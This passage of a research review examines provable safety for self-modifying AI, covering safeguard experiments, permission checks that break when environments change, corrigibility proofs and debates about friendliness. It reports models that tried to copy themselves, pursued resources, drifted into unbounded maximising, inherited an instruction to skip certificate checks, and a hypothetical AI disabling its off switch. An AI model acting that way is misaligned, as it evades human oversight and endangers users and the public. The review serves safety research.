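Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report better results with safeguards in place in *SAHOO*. They gave the model Qwen3-8B 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering, and let it revise its work for up to 20 cycles per task. The safeguards measured how far the answers had drifted, checked fixed constraints, and stopped the process if either result got too bad. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness.

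The model never violated a constraint in programming or mathematics, but it did so 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, mostly by making things up or being overconfident. A computer can easily check whether a program uses a forbidden library, whereas checking whether a statement is true requires facts about the world. The non-destruction property looks more like truthfulness in this respect. The experiment tested revised answers, not a chain of rewritten agents, and the paper gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within the limit.

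The 126 programming and mathematics tasks produced no violations. If they are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.4% of similar tasks would produce one. That is a very loose limit for a company worried about a single catastrophe. Tests like these can estimate how often a safety property fails, but they cannot show that it never will, however many runs succeed.

### When the world changes instead of the agent

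An invariant protects every successor only if the conditions in the proof stay the same. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when those conditions change, using programs that need permission before they act.

Suppose a program checks with a permission service before every protected action. To save time, an edit makes it store the result and check again only when the version number on the user's access token changes. The edited program passes every test. Later, the service starts letting users delegate their permissions, but withdrawing the original grant doesn't change the version number on the delegate's token. The edited program then keeps acting for delegates whose permission has been withdrawn, while the original program would still be correct because it checks every time.

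They ran 48 histories of repeated edits, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and another search system, and introduced a new rule of this kind after eight iterations. When the system ranked programs by their old scores, it kept selecting the same unsafe programs in 22 histories up to iteration 100, although the archive in each of those histories contained a correct program. When the system retested the archived programs under the new rule, it selected a correct one in all 48. However, six of the selected programs were still unsafe in separate tests that combined events in new ways.

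The usual advice to reject any doubtful change can also fail here. In 14 cases, the running program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program therefore left an unsafe one running, while going back to the original restored safety in all 14 cases. A gate for the non-destruction property would therefore need to recheck the current version when its surroundings change and have a safe fallback ready. If no earlier version is safe either, Zhang and colleagues recommend pausing.

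A self-improving system can also pass bad behaviour on to its successors. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents in which some training tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally distrust. The part of the system that makes improvements added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks.

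There is little evidence on how to undo such inheritance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found that most of the work is about keeping bad material out or containing it locally. Few studies repair the later versions and then check whether the problem returns once the agent resumes improving.

### Do language models drift into maximising?

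None of these experiments measured the seizure of resources. Two others from 2025 come closer, although neither involved self-modification.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) tested whether language models pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, when given some other task. It compared models trained directly to achieve results, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback. Sometimes a model asked to make money tried to copy itself, which is the pattern Benson-Tilsen and Soares derived mathematically. But a model that proposes copying itself in a test may be unable to do it, or may behave differently when the consequences are real.

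*BioBlue* (Pihlakas et al., 2025) tested models on long simulated tasks in which more is not always better, such as keeping a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature, or balancing several aims. The models often understood the task and did well at first. In some trials they then began to increase one quantity without limit and usually didn't recover, while in others they behaved well to the end.

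This is the closest existing evidence of a system becoming a maximiser without being asked to, and because the behaviour started late, a short test could miss it. However, the quantities were numbers in a simulation, and laboratories have since replaced the models in both studies. We can't tell from the 2025 results how often the newest models would fail.

### Where a proof could attach

A proof about the whole Darwin Gödel Machine is out of reach, because its behaviour depends on a large language model that nobody knows how to specify. But its agents cannot edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the language model. They also run in isolated environments with strict time limits, and a proof could cover the program that enforces those limits. If that program starts at most *n* runs and stops each one within *T* seconds, then

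total running time ≤ nT,

whatever the agents do to their own code. The argument is the purchasing program's again, with time in place of units bought. It fails if an agent can use a network connection to start a job on somebody else's computer, so the proof would have to cover the isolation too.

Proving that the language model's parameters never change would be even easier, but it would guarantee little. In Shao and colleagues' memory experiment, refusals fell by nearly half even though the parameters did not change.

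Some systems already have built-in checks. Pu and colleagues mention SEVerA, which uses a language model to search for programs and verifies them against explicit contracts, in settings where people can write the requirements formally. Luo and colleagues' review describes RegenHarness, a robot system that can change its own configuration but can't weaken the gate that approves changes. Both resemble the fixed checker that avoids the Löbian obstacle, and a company with a suitable specification could build on them.

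Keeping parts of a self-improving system fixed can limit its gains. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of their system in which the original agent made all the modifications and never improved at making them. It progressed at first, but its gains soon tapered off. They leave it to future work to make the archive and the choice of parents editable, and Hyperagents already lets the system rewrite its own improvement procedure. Making more parts editable may produce a more capable system, but it leaves less fixed code for a proof to cover.

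## What success or failure would imply for proving friendliness

Friendliness asks more of an AI than the non-destruction property does, so a proof of friendliness should be at least as hard to find. Write F(a) for the claim that an agent *a* is friendly, and N(a) for the claim that it has the non-destruction property. If a theory T proves both F(a) and "F(a) implies N(a)", it can combine them to prove N(a). Therefore

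if T ⊢ F(a) → N(a) and T can't prove N(a), then T can't prove F(a).

The same argument applies to the length of proofs. Suppose it takes ten pages to prove that F(a) implies N(a). Adding those ten pages to a proof of F(a) would give a proof of N(a). So if the shortest proof of N(a) were a million pages long, the shortest proof of F(a) could be at most about ten pages shorter.

The implication doesn't work in reverse. An AI that does nothing satisfies N, but it isn't friendly because it helps nobody.

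### When a friendly AI would break the rule

On any ordinary reading, F implies N, because an AI that turned the Earth into paperclips would not be acting for the good of humanity. But a formal version of F could fail to imply N in two ways. It might cover only the present agent, which could then build a destructive successor. Or it might allow a one-in-a-million chance that the AI causes a disaster, whereas N allows none.

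Nobody has a formal definition of friendliness (F), so nobody can yet prove that it rules out becoming a destructive resource maximiser. The implication could still be useful for testing proposed definitions. Yudkowsky required any definition of friendliness to settle the cases on which people already agree, so one that allowed an AI to strip the world for paperclips would fail.

The implication from F also fails if the company replaces N with a cruder condition that is easier to state, such as a cap of 10¹² joules a day. Launching one large rocket can take more energy than that, so a friendly AI might have to break the cap if humanity asked it to deflect an asteroid. Failing to prove that an AI respects the cap therefore leaves open whether someone could prove it friendly. If being friendly would require exceeding the cap to deflect the asteroid, a proof that the AI never exceeds it would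 also prove that the AI isn't friendly.

A similar problem came up in the discussion under Sotala's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. One reader suggested designing an AI to leave the Earth alone, to limit the damage from any mistake. Another asked how that would work, since an AI that was merely indifferent to the Earth would destroy it as a side effect of other plans, and one that blocked all contact between the Earth and the rest of the universe would trap people here permanently.

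| Result for a particular AI | What follows for N | What follows for F |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that it respects a strict cap | N holds, if the cap is strict enough | The AI isn't friendly if people will need it to exceed the cap |
| No proof that it respects the cap | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proof of N | N holds | F remains possible |
| No proof of N exists | N is unprovable | F is unprovable too, if F provably implies N |

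### Three kinds of failure

Researchers might fail to prove N because they can't define it, because the particular design they are studying doesn't allow a proof, or because no proof exists for any capable self-modifying AI. These failures would have different consequences for proving friendliness.

If nobody can define N, the argument about proofs doesn't apply, because there is no statement to prove. The implications for friendliness then depend on why N can't be defined. A formal definition of friendliness would have to specify what is good for people, and researchers could probably use it to define "of no value to anyone else". So if N is undefinable because nobody can formalise value, friendliness is undefinable too. But attempts to define N have also had trouble choosing a baseline to compare an AI's effects with. A definition of friendliness might not need a baseline, because it could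 rank whole histories of the world instead.

If N has a definition but no proof of N exists for a particular design, then no proof of friendliness exists for that design either. A company that knows this should stop looking for one, but it can still try a different design. Establishing that no proof exists is much harder than establishing that the company's own search has failed. A stronger set of axioms might also allow a proof that the original axioms did not.

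Some self-modifying agents provably satisfy N, such as one that rewrites itself but never affects the outside world. The most serious failure would be that N can't be proven for any self-modifying agent, so that claim would have to be limited to agents above some level of capability. If the limited claim were true, no agent above that level could be proven friendly, or proven to have any other property that provably implies N. Rice's theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't rule out a proof for any particular AI.

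### What a success would carry over

The Löbian obstacle arises whatever property an agent has to prove about its successors, so a workaround developed for N would probably help with friendliness. Proof checkers and automated provers would carry over unchanged, and a world model would carry over in part. A model that tracks energy and raw materials might be enough for N, but a friendly AI would also need to predict how its actions affect people's health, freedom and relationships.

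A proof of N would not define the good or show that the AI ever does anything useful. Setting a deadline can turn a promise of benefit into a safety property. For example, "the AI cures this disease by 2040" is false if the disease is still uncured when 2041 begins. A proof of that claim would still have to show that the AI succeeds in time, which requires detailed knowledge of how it plans.

In a reply to Sotala, Yudkowsky advised people to isolate a subproblem and find an answer they could know was a solution, because only this builds skill. That is a good reason to work on N. But he was addressing people who hoped to add safety to an AI that others had designed, and he predicted that they would soon find this harder than building the whole AI themselves. A proof of N might likewise depend on a design chosen to make the proof easy, which might be unsuitable for a friendly AI.

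### Corrigibility as a middle case

A company might aim for corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five requirements that Soares and three colleagues set out in 2015. The AI must shut down when people press its shutdown button, must not stop them from pressing it, and must not try to get it pressed. Any agents it builds must also respect shutdown. Within these limits, the AI must pursue its ordinary goal.

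These requirements go beyond harmlessness, since people must be able to correct mistakes that nobody foresaw, but meeting them doesn't require a definition of the good. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) had already designed a safety layer that counteracts an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, other forces might be strong enough to break the layer.

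F doesn't imply corrigibility, and corrigibility doesn't imply N, although it seems to lie between the two. Nayebi shows that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, or beneficial without being corrigible. Suppose carrying out a task is worth −2 to people, switching the AI off is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. A corrigible AI truthfully proposes the task, waits for approval, gets it, and does harm. Another AI disables its off switch and then does something mildly useful, so it is beneficial but not corrigible.

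A friendly AI might refuse a shutdown order that would cost lives, so we can infer nothing about friendliness from a failure to prove corrigibility. A corrigible AI could also violate N if an inattentive overseer approved one paperclip factory after another.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

A small set of requirements has another attraction, which Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, tries to quantify. The model treats alignment as a conversation among *k* participants, some human and some AI, about *m* objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The participants exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other. They are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, but in the worst case they must still exchange a number of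 bits at least proportional to

m × k² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of values doubles this minimum, and multiplying the number of participants, k, by ten multiplies it by 100. Nayebi's summary, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, treats the number of values as the more serious problem. AIs mostly need to agree with people rather than with each other, which would reduce the k² factor to k.

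For one broad class of conversations, in which each bit can change beliefs only by a limited factor, the minimum rises to

m × k² × (dν + log(1/ε)),

where *d* is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the participants' beliefs are at the start. A world described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. A single property such as N avoids the cost of many values because *m* is 1, but it doesn't avoid the cost of many states unless, like the purchasing program's limit, it depends on only a few of those facts.

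Participants with limited computing power do worse. In Nayebi's example, two participants start with the same beliefs, consider one objective and accept very loose agreement. The upper bound on the number of steps for one particular procedure is a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros, but this is not a proven minimum. A separate result does give a minimum for procedures that learn by sampling. If the participants disagree only about something that happens once in a trillion cases, they may need about a trillion samples to discover it.

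Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The theorems show that some sets of objectives are intractable to encode, but they don't show that human values are among them. A reader of the summary argued that most of the bits might be easy to obtain. Training on 30 trillion tokens provides about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, so a model may already contain most of the information about what matters to people, and someone may only need to point to it. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed, but maintained that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. The reader seems right about this, but what a network has learned about human values isn't yet a definition that a proof could use.

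### A guarantee for corrigible agents

Nayebi's corrigible agent has five separate scores, weighted so that success at the task can't outweigh the safety scores. In the basic version, the agent can propose an action and wait for approval, act without asking (which disables the off switch), or shut itself down.

If task scores lie between −1 and 1 and any significant side effect scores −1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet the theorem's conditions. The table compares the worst possible result of waiting with the best possible result of acting without asking.

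| What the score rewards | Weight | Waiting, at worst | Acting without asking, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| Keeping the off switch available | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Telling the truth | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| Avoiding side effects | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Doing the task | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **−1** | **−2** |

Waiting is better even in this extreme comparison, so the best policy always waits. Similar comparisons show that it also tells the truth and avoids side effects. The limit on the task score is essential because if making paperclips could score 1,000, these weights would no longer rule out acting without permission.

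The guarantee weakens gradually as errors grow in the AI's learned scores or its planning. With these weights, the chance of a violation in one round is at most about 2.3 times the combined error, so if the combined error is 0.01, the chance is at most about 2.3%.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. The proof requires the advantage of behaving well now to exceed anything the AI could gain later by behaving badly, so the AI must give very little weight to future rewards. Nayebi puts the highest workable discount factor at 1/3. But raising the weight on avoiding side effects also means raising the weights ranked above it, which reduces the limit to 1/11. With the weights in the table, the limit is 1/41. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to allow higher discount factors, but clipping them all to the same range would also shrink the advantage of behaving well now.

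Even then, the bound on the chance of a violation over T rounds is proportional to

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹.

With γ at 1/11, this comes to about 2.6 billion after ten rounds, so even a tiny error can make the bound useless. As in Tětek and colleagues' model, this happens because discounting makes later mistakes look negligible when viewed from the start.

Two other multi-round results guarantee less than they appear to. The first uses a score that runs from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have none. If the AI commits no violation, the chance that the score passes 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96%, which rules out very little. The second concerns benefit to people, and its formula gives a guarantee only if the least useful safe round is as useful as any round could be.

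The exact result matters most for N. If the AI makes no errors and its discount factor is low enough, it never violates the requirements. But Nayebi assumes that every agent the AI builds inherits the same five scores, which is what a gate would have to prove for a self-modifying agent.

One reader of the summary pointed out that people can't correct an AI if they are all dead, and wanted "don't kill all the humans" added to the core requirements. Designers would have to add this rule explicitly, and Nayebi replied that they could include it among the side effects the AI must avoid or rank it higher, alongside the off switch. Another reader worried that an AI uncertain about the future would spend all its effort on its highest priority and never reach the others. Nayebi answered that the safety scores test only the present step, and that waiting fully satisfies that priority. The reader accepted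 this, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that considered only the present step for safety and still planned ahead for its task.

### Checking an agent after tampering

An altered agent may no longer have the five scores. Nayebi proves, using the same construction as Alfonseca and colleagues, that no algorithm can determine for every altered agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking becomes feasible if it covers only a fixed number of steps, such as a few thousand tokens of output. A verifier runs the agent many times, adds random noise to protect private data, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated violation rate is below a quarter.

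This works for an agent that behaves the same way every time, because its true violation rate is either zero or one. But Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation during those steps, yet an agent that commits a violation in 10% of its runs would normally pass the check. Over ten periods of that length, it would have about a 65% chance of at least one violation. Nayebi recommends repeating short checks throughout an AI's use. That could detect later tampering, but it can't ensure that people survive the first violation.

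### What a merely harmless AI is worth

Some people doubt that a company needs friendliness at all. One participant in an online discussion thought that "prove the Riemann hypothesis without escaping from a sealed computer" looked easier to formalise than "do whatever humanity would want on reflection". Engineers can design aircraft without a theory of why boredom is bad, so an AI that designs aircraft shouldn't need one either. OpenAI's agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem without anyone first having to define the good of humanity.

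Others replied that a merely harmless AI would not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. Suppose 50 companies each build an AI with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39.5%. If one company proves its own AI safe, the chance falls only to about 38.9%. On this view, people need either a way to control what everyone builds or a friendly AI powerful enough to protect them.

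The participant who had made the comparison answered that people had used the same reasoning to justify nuclear weapons, and asked what could be more dangerous than one AI in control of the world. The reply was "another" AI, built by someone else. Both sides have a point. A friendly AI could protect people from other companies' AIs only if it could overrule those companies, and then any mistake in its definition of the good would affect everyone. A proof of N gives little protection if only one company uses it, but it could remove the risk of this particular catastrophe if the method were cheap enough for all 50 to adopt.

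Sotala made a related case for imperfect safety measures, arguing that developers who don't insist on friendliness will probably finish first. A 10% chance of achieving complete safety gives a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas a 40% chance of achieving measures that work 40% of the time gives 16%. Yudkowsky objected that such measures would almost never work, because their risk accumulates with each self-modification. His objection supports proof over guesswork, but it doesn't favour friendliness over N, since a proof of N would also stop the risk of destruction from accumulating.

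A harmless AI could also help people make later AIs safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI left in permanent charge of the future would need almost exactly the right values, because pursuing slightly wrong ones to the extreme could leave a world people would find nearly worthless. He would instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and use their work to make the next generation safer. Such AIs could be safe despite more errors in their values, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it disagrees with people about some pictures.

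N alone would not provide this, because an AI that does nothing could satisfy N but couldn't help with research. The company would also have to show that its AI follows instructions well enough to be useful. An AI that pursues long-term goals might also find a harmful plan that none of its refusals cover. Carlsmith thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power, and wants people to move on quickly if they ever have to try it.
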